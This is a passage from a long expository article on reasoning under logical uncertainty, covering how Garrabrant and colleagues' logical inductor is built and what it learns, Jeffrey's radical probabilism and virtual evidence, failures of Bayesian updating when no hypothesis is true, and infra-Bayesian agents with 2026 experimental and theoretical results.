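The prices have to be ones that traders can't exploit, but the traders' orders depend on the prices. For example, a sentence could be true if and only if its own price on day n is below 50 cents. A trader that buys it below 50 cents and sells it at 50 cents or more profits at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only continuous strategies, in which a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. If such a trader buys at 49 cents and sells at 51, it must do neither at some price in between. In the digit example, the trader could sell nothing at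 14 cents or less, a full share at 18 cents or more, and a fraction of a share in between.

The first part of the algorithm, the market maker, takes a single trader's strategy for the day and looks for prices at which the trader can't profit. The strategy involves only finitely many sentences. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that takes any list of prices for these sentences, adds to each price the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices (or subtracts the number it would sell), and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. The rule is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one list unchanged. At those prices, the trader buys a share only if it costs $1 and sells one only if its price is zero. Neither trade can make a profit, since a share always pays between $0 and $1.

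For example, suppose a trader compares φ, which costs x, with "not not φ", which costs y. It buys y − x shares of φ and sells the same number of shares of "not not φ". (If y − x is negative, it sells φ and buys "not not φ".) The rule changes the price of φ to x + (y − x) = y and the price of "not not φ" to x. Applying the rule repeatedly would swap the prices back and forth, though it would leave equal prices unchanged. The market maker instead tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. These gains add up to at most $1 over all days.

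This handles one trader, but there are infinitely many, so the algorithm combines them into one. If it simply added up their orders, one trader's unlimited losses could cancel another's gains. The second part therefore gives each trader a budget of b dollars. It scales down any order that could put the trader more than b dollars in debt in a plausible world, and permanently stops the trader once its holdings have been worth −b dollars or less in such a world. A trader that exploits the prices has limited possible losses, so a large enough budget never interferes with it.

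The third part, the trading firm, combines the traders. To list them all, it pairs every program with every polynomial time limit, and treats a program that exceeds its limit as making no trade that day. It then adds up all the orders, giving the kth trader with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2^(−k−b). The most the firm can lose, in dollars, is

Σ b × 2^(−k−b) = 2

where the sum runs over all positive whole numbers k and b. If some trader exploits the prices, the firm receives a fixed fraction of that trader's unlimited gains and loses at most $2 on the rest, so the firm exploits them too. (The kth trader joins only on day k, which helps to keep each day's calculation finite.)

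Each day the firm produces its combined strategy and the market maker sets prices against it. The firm can never gain more than $1 in total, so it doesn't exploit the prices, and therefore no efficient trader does.

The firm runs more and more traders over time, so it isn't an efficient trader. The reasoner has to simulate the firm and then search for prices, which takes far more computation than any efficient trader can use. The theory mainly limits the traders' computation. The reasoner only has to be a program that eventually finishes each day's work.

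### What a logical inductor learns

The proofs of the main properties mostly take the same form: if the prices lacked the property, some efficient trader could exploit them.

For instance, the price of each sentence must converge. If it kept falling below 0.4 and rising above 0.6, a trader could buy a share low and sell it high, gaining at least 20 cents each time without ever owning more than one share. So nobody can push the price up and down forever by choosing what to prove, though this is possible with a reasoner that conditions on each new proof.

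The limiting prices are coherent, so theorems have price 1, contradictions have price 0, and the prices of all other sentences obey the rules of probability. Demski's 2012 procedure had already achieved this. Getting theorems right in the limit is easy, because a program could start every price at 0 and raise a sentence's price to 1 when the deductive process outputs it.

Logical inductors are new in that they can predict theorems before the process proves them. Suppose a program can quickly write out a sequence of theorems whose proofs are enormous. From some day on, the price of the nth theorem is close to 1 on day n, even if the process will take another 2ⁿ days to prove it. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy began trusting Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of them.

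Logical inductors learn relations between sentences in the same way. If it is provable for each input that a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2, then the prices of these three outputs on the nth input add up to about 1 by day n, long before the program finishes. Similarly, if exactly three sentences in every group of seven are true but nobody can tell which, the seven prices will add up to about 3. The earlier methods could either recognise such relations or learn frequencies, as in the example with the digits of pi, but not both.

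Calibration is harder to guarantee. If a reasoner is well calibrated, about 80% of the sentences it prices at 0.8 are true. But suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the sentences in each block are all true if a certain unpredictable digit of pi is even, and all false otherwise. A sensible price for each sentence is 0.5. At the end of each block, that block makes up more than 90% of the sentences so far, so the share of true sentences is either above 90% or below 10%. For sequences like this, the theorem guarantees only that the average error repeatedly returns towards zero. The average error converges to zero if the share of true sentences converges. It also converges to zero on those sentences for which the reasoner can find out whether earlier ones were true before pricing the next.

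A logical inductor also learns about its own prices. Suppose the nth sentence in a series is true if and only if its own price on day n is below 0.8. The prices of these sentences converge to 0.8, and end up so close to it that no trader can predict which side the next one will be on. The sentences then look true about 80% of the time to any efficient test.

The inductor's current price for a sentence also comes to match the price it expects to set later. Roughly, conditional on its later price for a sentence being above 0.95, its current price for that sentence is at least 0.95. The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly, because some self-referential sentences are true only if their future price is low, and the inductor shouldn't trust a high future price for those sentences.

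Finally, a logical inductor can do the work of Solomonoff's universal prior M, which the paper calls the universal semimeasure. Add to the language a series of new symbols b₁, b₂ and so on, about which the axioms say nothing, and let them stand for the bits of a sequence. The limiting prices P∞ then satisfy

P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for every string of bits x, where C is a positive constant. In the limit, the inductor therefore predicts as well as Solomonoff's reasoner, up to a limited total penalty. The reverse doesn't hold for any constant. P∞ gives a positive probability to the set of all complete, consistent extensions of the axioms of arithmetic, but M gives this set a probability of zero.

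### Guarantees without a deadline

These guarantees are all about the long run. The nth theorem has a price near 1 on day n only from some day onwards, and no program can calculate that day in general. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price stays within that margin of 1 if the sentence is a theorem. Then one could use it to decide which sentences are theorems, which is impossible.

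One can also replace a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days with nonsense, and it will still be a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore doesn't determine what credence anyone should have had in 2010 that the ten trillionth digit of pi was a 5. It applies only to endless series of such questions, so a reasoner can satisfy it while being badly wrong about any particular one.

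The paper lists seventeen properties that people have wanted in a reasoner with limited knowledge of logic. Logical inductors have twelve of them, some only in the limit, and lack three.

The first property logical inductors lack is growing certainty about a general law as its instances turn out to be true. One example is the claim that arithmetic contains no contradiction. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor learns to assign a price near 1, by day n, to the claim that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) symbols or fewer. But if arithmetic is consistent, its axioms can't prove that it is, and the price of the unrestricted claim never converges to 1. Sawin and Demski's theorem rules out this kind of learning for any computable method that has the other properties Garrabrant and colleagues wanted to keep, so the limitation isn't specific to their algorithm.

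Logical inductors are also inefficient, and they have no way to select which questions to work on. The algorithm processes more traders and sentences each day, and a user can't direct it to focus on one conjecture.

It is unclear whether the inductor has the remaining two properties. The first is giving sensible answers about what would follow if a false mathematical claim were true. The inductor's conditional credences are probably reasonable before the process refutes the claim, but no theorem guarantees this. The second is giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence, as general relativity did for Mercury's orbit. The inductor keeps finding new patterns in old data, but only by going through every efficient method of detecting patterns, which explains little about how a scientist comes up with a theory.

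### What comes from de Finetti and from Solomonoff

The idea of treating credences as prices, and deriving their other properties from the fact that nobody can exploit them, comes from de Finetti. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors for only two of the twelve properties: a computer can calculate the prices, and no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from these two. Their proof that the limiting prices are coherent is close to de Finetti's argument. Suppose the process has shown that φ and ψ exclude each other, but a share of "φ or ψ" stays cheaper than one share of each together. A trader can then profit every day by buying a share of "φ or ψ" and selling one share each of φ and ψ.

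Even so, the criterion differs from de Finetti's both in the computing power of the bookies and in allowing some sure losses. A single sure loss of one cent fails his test, but a logical inductor can take many sure losses as long as no trader that limits its risk can make unlimited profits.

The bigger difference is that the traders take risks. A Dutch book must make a profit in every possible case, but a trader exploits the prices if its possible losses are limited and its possible gains are unlimited. Suppose that the axioms neither prove nor refute φ and that its price is falling to zero. A trader buys one share for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25 cents, another for at most 12.5 cents, and so on. It never spends more than $1 in total, but if φ is true, its gains grow without limit. This counts as exploiting the prices even though the trader may never collect any money. The price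 of φ therefore can't fall to zero, whereas de Finetti allowed people to give a credence of 0 to something possible.

Risk-taking traders also make long-run frequencies matter. Someone could give each distant digit a credence of 0.2 of being a 7, divide the other 0.8 among the remaining nine values, and never change these numbers whatever they learn about other digits. If we ignore what this person could have computed, de Finetti would have no objection. A logical inductor can't behave like this if only a tenth of the digits are 7s. This requirement is stronger than coherence, and the resulting guarantee is better in one respect than the convergence theorems Weisberg criticised, because it holds whatever the reasoner believes. Like those theorems, though, it ensures success only in the infinite limit.

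The trading firm's method of combining traders comes from Solomonoff. The firm lists every program of a certain kind, gives later programs smaller weights, and lets the successful ones gain influence. The weights depend on the order of the list, much as Solomonoff's depend on the reference machine. But Solomonoff's programs have to predict the data, while a trader can simply correct prices when a sentence and its negation don't cost $1 together, even if its programmer doesn't know what the sentence means.

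A logical inductor arrives at 1/10 for each value of an unknown digit because traders would profit from any other price in the long run. Jaynes's requirement that equal states of knowledge get equal probabilities also gives 1/10, but the construction doesn't use it. If a tenth of the digits were 7s and a fifth were 8s, the inductor would learn those frequencies instead.

There are many different logical inductors, because one can reorder the list of traders or change the order in which the market maker tries out prices. In the example of φ and "not not φ", any pair of equal prices works, and the market maker takes the first it finds. Two logical inductors that use the same axioms agree in the limit about every sentence that those axioms settle, and both learn the same frequencies. But they can converge to different prices for a sentence that the axioms leave open, and on any particular day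 they can disagree about anything. The criterion therefore doesn't determine the unique set of credences that objective Bayesianism would require. Like de Finetti's criterion, it allows many sets of credences, but in the long run it excludes far more than his does.

### Later work and criticism

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* calls this construction the "crown jewel" of work on logical uncertainty. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) extends the approach from credences to decisions. Its agents face a series of decision problems, including bets on remote digits of pi and games against other agents, and need not be logically omniscient. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces logical induction when discussing programs that read each other's code and cooperate only if they can prove that the other will. A proof search with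 a fixed budget either succeeds or fails, whereas a logical inductor could assign a degree of confidence that the other program will cooperate.

Critics have mostly objected that the theory doesn't explain why a mathematician believes a conjecture. In the discussion below Yuan's post, the philosopher David Corfield called this one of the most interesting questions in the field and thought the paper had little to offer on it. His example was the Poincaré conjecture. Experts had reached no consensus on it before William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that included it. Evidence for the broader conjecture had no direct bearing on Poincaré's, but it convinced them that both were true. Corfield thought mathematicians rely on analogies like this in most of their important decisions about what to work on.

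Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper, replied that a logical inductor will learn from any analogy that an efficient program can detect. Suppose two series of sentences are about two different kinds of object, and corresponding sentences are usually both true or both false. The inductor will give corresponding sentences similar prices, except where it has learned to predict the differences. The mathematician Mike Shulman found this philosophically interesting but doubted that many real analogies match up sentences one for one. Benson-Tilsen answered that if mathematicians have any repeatable procedure for making good guesses, presumably some efficient trader uses it, and the inductor must eventually do at least as well.

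That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Corfield's question. It only shows that a good method is somewhere on the list of traders, perhaps with a weight so small that it would take an extremely long time to influence any price. The same argument applies to any other method of reasoning that a program can carry out quickly, so it doesn't show what distinguishes the good ones. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) admit in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* that the way their inductor updates its credences is "not very transparent" and that a more principled account may be possible.

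*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) also looks for such an account, but it studies estimates based on arguments about the particular question. A logical inductor instead relies on algorithms that have done well so far, which makes its reasoning inductive. The paper builds on a 2022 proposal by Christiano and colleagues to presume that two quantities are independent until somebody gives an argument that they aren't.

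Prime numbers illustrate the difference. As Yuan notes, 1/ln N is a reasonable first guess at the probability that a large number N is prime. For a number near 10¹⁰⁰, this is about 1/230. Someone who then notices that N is odd should double the estimate to about 1/115, because half of all numbers are even and practically none of those are prime. They can see why the estimate should change, and by how much, the first time they meet such a number. A logical inductor will also come to assign odd numbers a higher probability of being prime than even ones, but the criterion doesn't require this for any particular number. The change comes from traders profiting on earlier cases.

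## Updating beliefs when thinking takes time and no hypothesis is exactly true

Jaynes and de Finetti both told people to change their credences by conditioning. That advice suits a reasoner who has already worked out what its evidence implies. The best guarantees for conditioning also require the truth to be among the hypotheses the reasoner started with. A machine in the real world is unlikely to meet either condition. A logical inductor finds its new prices each day by a search rather than by conditioning on what it has just learned.

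### What conditioning assumes

Abram Demski, whose prior over mathematical statements MIRI had studied, listed the assumptions in a 2020 essay called *Radical Probabilism*. The title is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's name for his own view, which Jeffrey had been developing since the 1950s. Besides coherence, conditioning assumes the following:

- Observations are certain. Whoever learns E gives E a credence of 1.
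- Conditional credences stay fixed. Learning E doesn't change the credence in H given E. Philosophers call this rigidity.
- Only observation changes belief.

If the new credence in E is 1, the new credence in H equals the new credence in H given E. By rigidity, this equals the old credence in H given E, as conditioning requires.

Jeffrey thought a rational person could break all of these. In *Probabilism and Induction*, he describes someone who tries to guess a stranger's weight by weighing another person of apparently similar build. Beforehand, the guesser expects both to weigh the same, somewhere between 155 and 175 pounds. If the scale shows 168, that is a sensible guess for the stranger. If it shows 120, the guesser may well decide that the two people weren't alike after all. Jeffrey held that the laws of probability needn't determine what to believe next, just as logic needn't determine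 which of several inconsistent premises to give up. In this he followed de Finetti, who considered those laws the only universally valid rules.

A classical Bayesian would say that the guesser should have had a credence about the stranger's weight for each possible reading of the scale. An ideal reasoner might have all these credences, but Jeffrey was writing about people whose opinions are mostly vague and incomplete.

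Philosophers still dispute rigidity. Yablo (2026), in *Fine-Grained Evidence*, argues for dropping it when someone learns that a statement is true and also changes their mind about what makes it true. For example, someone might learn that a parcel came from either Ann or Bob by noticing handwriting that looks like Ann's. Their credence that it came from Ann, given that it came from one of the two, then goes up, which violates rigidity. Here too, a classical Bayesian can reply that the person also learned something about the handwriting and should condition on everything they learned.

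### The betting argument and its gap

The philosopher David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for conditioning in the early 1970s. The coin from earlier is either fair or lands heads three times in four, and its finder gives each possibility a credence of 0.5. Their credence in heads is then 0.625, and their credence that the coin is lopsided, given that it lands heads, is 0.6. Suppose they plan to move to 0.7 after seeing heads. A bookie who knows this can do three things:

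1. Before the toss, buy from the finder for 60 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is lopsided, with a refund if it lands tails.
2. Also before the toss, buy from the finder for 3 cents a ticket that pays 8 cents if the coin lands tails.
3. If it lands heads, sell the finder for 70 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the coin is lopsided.

After heads, the two $1 tickets cancel out. The finder has lost 10 cents on them and made 3 cents on the other ticket, so they are down 7 cents. After tails, they refund the 60 cents and pay out 8 cents on the ticket they sold for 3, so they are down 5 cents. Each price was fair by the finder's credences when they agreed to it. If they had planned to move to 0.5 instead, the bookie would have sold in step 1 and bought in step 3.

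The bookie therefore has to know before the toss whether the finder's probability will end up above or below 0.6. If the finder plans to think more after seeing the coin, and nobody can predict the result, a bookie may still guess right and make money, but de Finetti's test only counts guaranteed profits. On Demski's reading, the argument applies only to people who know how they will update, and it shows that they should plan to condition.

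Demski argues that such people's present credence must still equal the average of the credences they expect to have later, because otherwise a bookie could exploit them by combining bets on the coin today with bets on their future credence. So the finder's credence after heads may end up at 0.7 or 0.5, provided that they now think the two equally likely. This argument applies only to a reasoner that has credences about its own later credences, which is a strong requirement.

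### Evidence that falls short of certainty

Suppose the finder glimpses the coin in poor light and becomes 80% confident that it shows heads. There may be no statement of which they are now certain. Jeffrey's rule for this case, called Jeffrey updating, is

P_new(H) = c × P(H | E) + (1 − c) × P(H | not E)

where c is the new credence in E. The credence that the coin is lopsided is 0.6 given heads and 1/3 given tails, so it becomes 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 0.55. When c is 1, the rule is the same as conditioning. It gives up the certainty of observations but keeps rigidity.

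A classical Bayesian would look for something the finder did observe with certainty, such as having seen a shape that looked like heads. In Demski's essay, Jeffrey replies that humans observe nothing with certainty. The retina processes light before sending any signal to the brain, the optic nerve adds noise, and the visual cortex processes the signal again. This argument applies better to people than to machines, because an engineer can treat the bits from a camera as certain and then infer what the camera was probably pointing at. But even a machine may respond imperfectly to its own sensors. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes an agent whose beliefs don't perfectly track the state of its thermometer, so that nothing plays the usual role of evidence. He recommends a Jeffrey update on hypotheses about the temperature.

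Jeffrey updates are awkward because their order can change the result. Demski illustrates this with two statements, A and B. A reasoner gives 30% to both being true, 20% to A alone, 20% to B alone and 30% to neither, so each statement has a credence of 50%. If the reasoner uses Jeffrey's rule to raise B to 60% and then A to 60%, it ends up with different probabilities than if it had raised A first.

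The alternative is virtual evidence, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended. The reasoner states how many times more probable the experience would be if B were true than if B were false, and multiplies the odds of B by that ratio. They don't have to describe the experience. To take B from 50% to 60%, the ratio must be 3 to 2. The table shows the result of applying the same ratio to A as well.

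| | Both | A only | B only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Jeffrey update on B, then A | 41.5% | 18.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Jeffrey update on A, then B | 41.5% | 20% | 18.5% | 20% |
| Virtual evidence, either order | 42.9% | 19.0% | 19.0% | 19.0% |

Virtual evidence multiplies the odds by a ratio, so the order of the updates doesn't change the result. Under Jeffrey's rule the order does matter here, because A and B are correlated. Raising B to 60% already raises A to 52%, and moving A from 52% to 60% takes a ratio of only about 1.38 to 1, compared with 1.5 to 1 from 50%. The two orders therefore amount to different evidence, and neither is a mistake. The choice between the two methods depends on whether "60%" is someone's final opinion or a measure of the strength of what they have just seen.

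The difference is useful when people combine expert opinions. In another of Demski's examples, a metallurgist examines an artefact that might be the work of aliens and reports that the test results are four times as probable if it was made on Earth as if aliens made it. An anthropologist reports that the style is half as probable if it was made on Earth. If the two judgements are independent, together they favour Earth by 2 to 1, and someone who started at 3 to 1 moves to 6 to 1. If the experts had reported only their final credences, nobody could tell how much of each came from the evidence and how much from the expert's prior.

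A classical Bayesian can handle this by adding "the metallurgist reported such and such" to the list of possible events and conditioning on it, which gives the same answer. Virtual evidence only removes the need to say how probable the report was beforehand.

### Changing one's mind by thinking

Jeffrey seems to have had no interest in computation. Demski came to radical probabilism through logical uncertainty and found it hard to see why anyone would care about the theory without that motive. He was impressed that Jeffrey had got so far without it.

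Take a program that runs a quick heuristic on an enormous number and becomes 99% confident that the number is prime. It has observed nothing new about the world. It isn't certain of the result, yet its other beliefs about the number ought to change too, and a Jeffrey update will change them. It also couldn't have told anyone beforehand where its credence would end up. One might object that a machine's way of updating is a formula, so that a bookie can predict it and the betting argument applies after all. But having the text of a program isn't the same as knowing its output, and often the only way to find out is to run it. (A bookie with a faster computer could still do so first, which is why logical induction limits how much computing the bookies can do.)

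A classical Bayesian can treat the heuristic's output as one more observation if one can say in advance how often it outputs "prime" for primes and for other numbers. This works much less well for a logical inductor, whose prices result from the orders of many traders at once. Any change in credences that doesn't raise one from 0 can be written as virtual evidence, but for the inductor one has to find the new prices first and then work out which evidence would have led to them. Bayes's theorem still holds for the change, but it isn't used to calculate the new credences.

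A more serious complaint is that Jeffrey provides no method for updating. Demski's essay has Jeffrey answer that people may update however they want, which may be good philosophy, but a designer can't implement it. Demski says the essay offers no new tools for practical reasoning and refers readers to logical induction for an account of where good updates come from. Demski also credits radical probabilists with guarantees that conditioning lacks, while calling their view a generalisation of the classical one. These claims conflict, because a theory that permits everything conditioning permits can't also guarantee more. Demski later conceded this in a discussion. The extra guarantees come from logical induction's stricter betting test, not from dropping the assumptions behind conditioning.

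### When every hypothesis is false

Realizability is the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the reasoner considers. The reasoner's prior contains a grain of truth if it also gives the true environment a probability above 0, however small.

Demski's example of what can happen otherwise has a reasoner who believes that a coin lands heads either one time in three or two times in three, and gives each hypothesis a credence of 0.5. In fact the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of 2/3 and each tail halves them, so after any number of tosses the odds are

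2^(heads − tails) to 1

With a fair coin, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk. With probability 1, it returns to zero infinitely often, and each return puts the credences back at one half. The next toss moves them to 2/3 and 1/3, so they never settle. Between returns, the walk wanders far in both directions. A lead of ten gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and after 10,000 tosses the chance that one side leads by at least ten is about 93%. So at a typical moment the reasoner is more than 99.9% sure of a false hypothesis, and it occasionally becomes just as sure of the other one.

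Bayesian theory doesn't rule this out, because its convergence theorems hold with probability 1 according to the reasoner's own prior. This reasoner is certain that its credences will settle, and they would if either hypothesis were true. The statistician Philip Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent forecaster who learns how each forecast turned out must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run. This reasoner is therefore certain of its calibration too, but because the coin is fair, heads comes up half the time even when the reasoner gives it a probability of about 2/3.

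If the agent's prior has a grain of truth, meaning that it gives the true hypothesis nonzero probability, the guarantees also hold in the actual world. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) cites a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that such an agent's predictions come to match the true probabilities as long as it keeps to the same policy. The agent may stay wrong about what would have happened under another policy.

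Even without a grain of truth, the reasoner's total logarithmic penalty exceeds that of its best hypothesis by at most a fixed amount, as with the universal prior. For the coin, that amount is 0.69 with natural logarithms. The reasoner therefore does almost as well as the better of its two hypotheses, but both predict poorly, so it does about 0.06 worse per toss than someone who assigns heads a probability of one half every time.

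A larger set of hypotheses would help with this coin, but other sequences would still cause trouble. A reasoner with the Beta(1, 1) prior, which spreads probability evenly over all biases, would soon learn that the coin is fair. Gelb describes a sequence that this reasoner keeps predicting badly. It starts with one head, two tails, four heads and eight tails, and each run is twice as long as the last. After 31 tosses there have been 21 heads, so the reasoner gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3, and the next 32 tosses are all tails. It makes the same kind of mistake at the end of every run and takes longer to correct it each time. One can add a hypothesis about doubling runs, but then somebody can think of another sequence that causes the same problem.

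Solomonoff's universal prior takes this remedy to its limit, but no computer can run it, and a reasoner that can be run can only use hypotheses it has time for. The world contains that reasoner and other minds and machines at least as complicated. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game repeatedly and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some set. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may not belong to it, and if Alice uses such a strategy, Bob's assumption about her is false.

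A commenter on Gelb's post doubted that a learner must be able to compute its hypotheses. Suppose a learner has to work out which of two functions it is dealing with. Given a network, one function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, and the other returns the size of the largest group with no connections between them. Both are very hard to compute for large networks. But a learner who may choose the network can submit one in which every point is connected to every other. The first function would return the number of points and the second would return 1, so the answer identifies the function. The reply was that such cases are contrived, and that no set of hypotheses that people could write down and a machine could learn is likely to contain an exact description of the universe. The reply is convincing about the universe, but the example shows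 that a learner can identify a rule it couldn't apply.

### Learning part of the truth

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, proposed another approach in August 2020 with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. A reasoner that can't describe its environment exactly may still be able to learn simple properties of it, for instance that every other bit is a 0. Kosoy and Appel point out that logical inductors already don't require realizability, but inductors only make predictions, and they wanted something similar for agents that act. Kosoy said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that infra-Bayesianism was meant to deal with non-realizability in reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards.

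An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions. For example, "every other bit is a 0" is the set of all distributions that make every other bit a 0, with no restriction on the remaining bits. As in Wyeth and Hutter's treatment of missing probability, the agent picks the policy whose worst expected result across the set is best, rather than averaging over the set. It acts as if an adversary, which Kosoy and Appel call Murphy, were choosing the environment.

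Much of this comes from the theory of imprecise probability, which has a long history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014). Isaac Levi called a closed convex set of distributions a credal set, and Peter Walley built a general theory of such sets in 1991. Walley's theory allows a person's buying and selling prices for a ticket to differ, whereas de Finetti's used a single price for both. Someone who buys at 30 cents and sells at 70 has probabilities from 0.3 to 0.7. Jeffrey also represented vague opinions by convex sets.

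One motive for using such sets is an experiment described by Daniel Ellsberg and recounted in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024). One urn holds equal numbers of red and black balls, and another holds them in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on the known urn whichever colour wins. No single probability for the unknown urn explains this preference, since red and black can't both be less probable than one half. But if the probability of red lies anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a bet that pays $1 on either colour from the unknown urn could be worth as little as 30 cents, while the same bet on the known urn is worth 50 cents. Jaynes would have given red a probability of one half for both urns and seen no reason to prefer one.

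### A bet that a Bayesian accepts and loses

Gelb uses a bet to argue that a single distribution isn't enough. The answers to two yes-or-no questions are independent, and each is equally likely to be yes or no. Omega, a predictor that knows the answers and can foresee how its opponent will reply, picks one of the questions. The opponent may answer it or decline, winning $1.10 for a right answer and losing $1 for a wrong one.

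Bob is a Bayesian who assumes that his reply can't affect which question Omega has already picked. Whatever single distribution he holds, the answer to the question in front of him is either yes with a probability of at least one half or no with a probability of at least one half. By giving the more probable answer, he expects to gain at least 0.5 × $1.10 − 0.5 × $1, or 5 cents, so he always bets. But he would have been right on both questions only a quarter of the time. In all other cases Omega asks one that he gets wrong. His average result is

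0.25 × $1.10 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.475

per round. Gelb calls this a Dutch book. In the strict sense it isn't, because Bob wins a quarter of the rounds and Omega knows things he doesn't, but over many rounds he is practically certain to lose.

Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a set that includes every way Omega might pick the question. For any pair of answers she might choose, she loses an average of 47.5 cents under some member of the set. Declining is worth exactly 0 under every member, so she declines.

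Bob could save himself by supposing that his reply influences Omega's earlier choice, though Gelb considers this an odd belief about cause and effect. Both of them could also toss a fair coin to choose each reply, which would make them right half the time whatever Omega asks and gain them 5 cents a round on average. This works only if Omega can't foresee the toss, and Kosoy and Appel deliberately don't assume that an agent has a source of randomness that its environment can't read.

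### Why sets of distributions aren't enough

Kosoy and Appel found no good way to update plain sets of distributions. In their example, an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them:

- In the first, it gets 1 for naming the side that landed and 0 otherwise.
- In the second, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says. After heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

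Always saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that landed is worth 1 and 0.25, so its worst case is 0.25. The agent should therefore plan to say "tails" every time. Suppose the coin then lands heads. Both environments made heads equally probable, so an ordinary update leaves the set unchanged. Saying "heads" is now worth 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The worst case is 0 either way, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

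Kosoy and Appel's solution is to keep a record of what the agent would have received if the coin had landed tails. After an observation, each member of the set gives a policy the value

λ × (expected reward from here on) + b

where λ is the probability that this member gave to the observation, and b is the expected reward from the cases that didn't happen, weighted by their probability. Here λ is 0.5 for both environments, and b is 0.5 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Saying "heads" is then worth 1 or 0.25 and saying "tails" 0.5 or 0.75, exactly as in the original plan. (A final step rescales the values.) If there is only one distribution, b is the same for every option, and the rule reduces to conditioning.

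In infra-Bayesianism, what an agent believes after seeing evidence depends on what it wants, because b depends on the rewards and on what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose. This is a larger break with Jaynes and de Finetti than the use of sets, since for them a person's beliefs after seeing evidence don't depend on what the person wants.

### Costs and the state of the work in 2026

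In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues published the first working infra-Bayesian agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. They tested it on a choice between two arms, one giving a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent does not assign a probability to being in a risky world and plans for the worst case. Aryal and colleagues measured regret, which is how much lower an agent's expected reward is than that of someone who knows which world the agent is in.

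| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 99% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian who expects 1% | 0.4 |

Caution leads to very high regret when the world is mostly safe. A regret of 39.6 is equivalent to pulling the worse arm 99 times. The infra-Bayesian agent beats a Bayesian only if the Bayesian's prior is badly wrong, and even that prior gives the risky world a credence of 1%. Because this prior doesn't rule out the true world, the experiment tests a bad prior rather than non-realizability, the problem the theory was invented to address.

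The agent can also fail to learn where a person would. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, one arm gives a reward with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism may reset both probabilities at every step. The agent always pulls the second arm because its lowest possible probability is higher. It would keep doing so however often the first arm did better, since an adversary might be making that arm look attractive, and this wastes reward if there is no adversary. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their agents' regret still grows in proportion to time, and their work so far covers only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

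The designer also has to choose the sets. If a set includes too many possibilities, every action may have a terrible worst case, leaving the agent no reason to prefer one over another. If it includes too few, it may again leave out the truth. Choosing a set is less demanding than specifying an exact prior, but two designers with the same information can still choose different sets, and the theory doesn't determine which is right.

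The theory has advanced further than the experiments. Kosoy and Pathak study problems they call robust bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks an arm. For each arm, the true hypothesis specifies only a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary picks one from the chosen arm's set each round. The learner doesn't know the true hypothesis and tries to earn as much as the best arm guarantees under it. Kosoy had shown in a 2024 paper that for a large class of these problems the total shortfall after T rounds grows only like √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. That paper didn't cover how much computation this takes.

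In October 2026 Kosoy and Pathak gave the first polynomial-time method. It applies when the arms and the outcomes each form a ball and each hypothesis consists of linear equations relating an arm to its average outcome. The shortfall of their own version grew like T^(2/3) over T rounds. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, reduced this to √T, up to logarithmic factors. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is a reduction from 10,000 to 1,000. Small changes to the problem, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, make it NP-hard, so it almost certainly has no fast general solution. In one of their examples, learning is hard even though finding the best arm is easy once the hypothesis is known.

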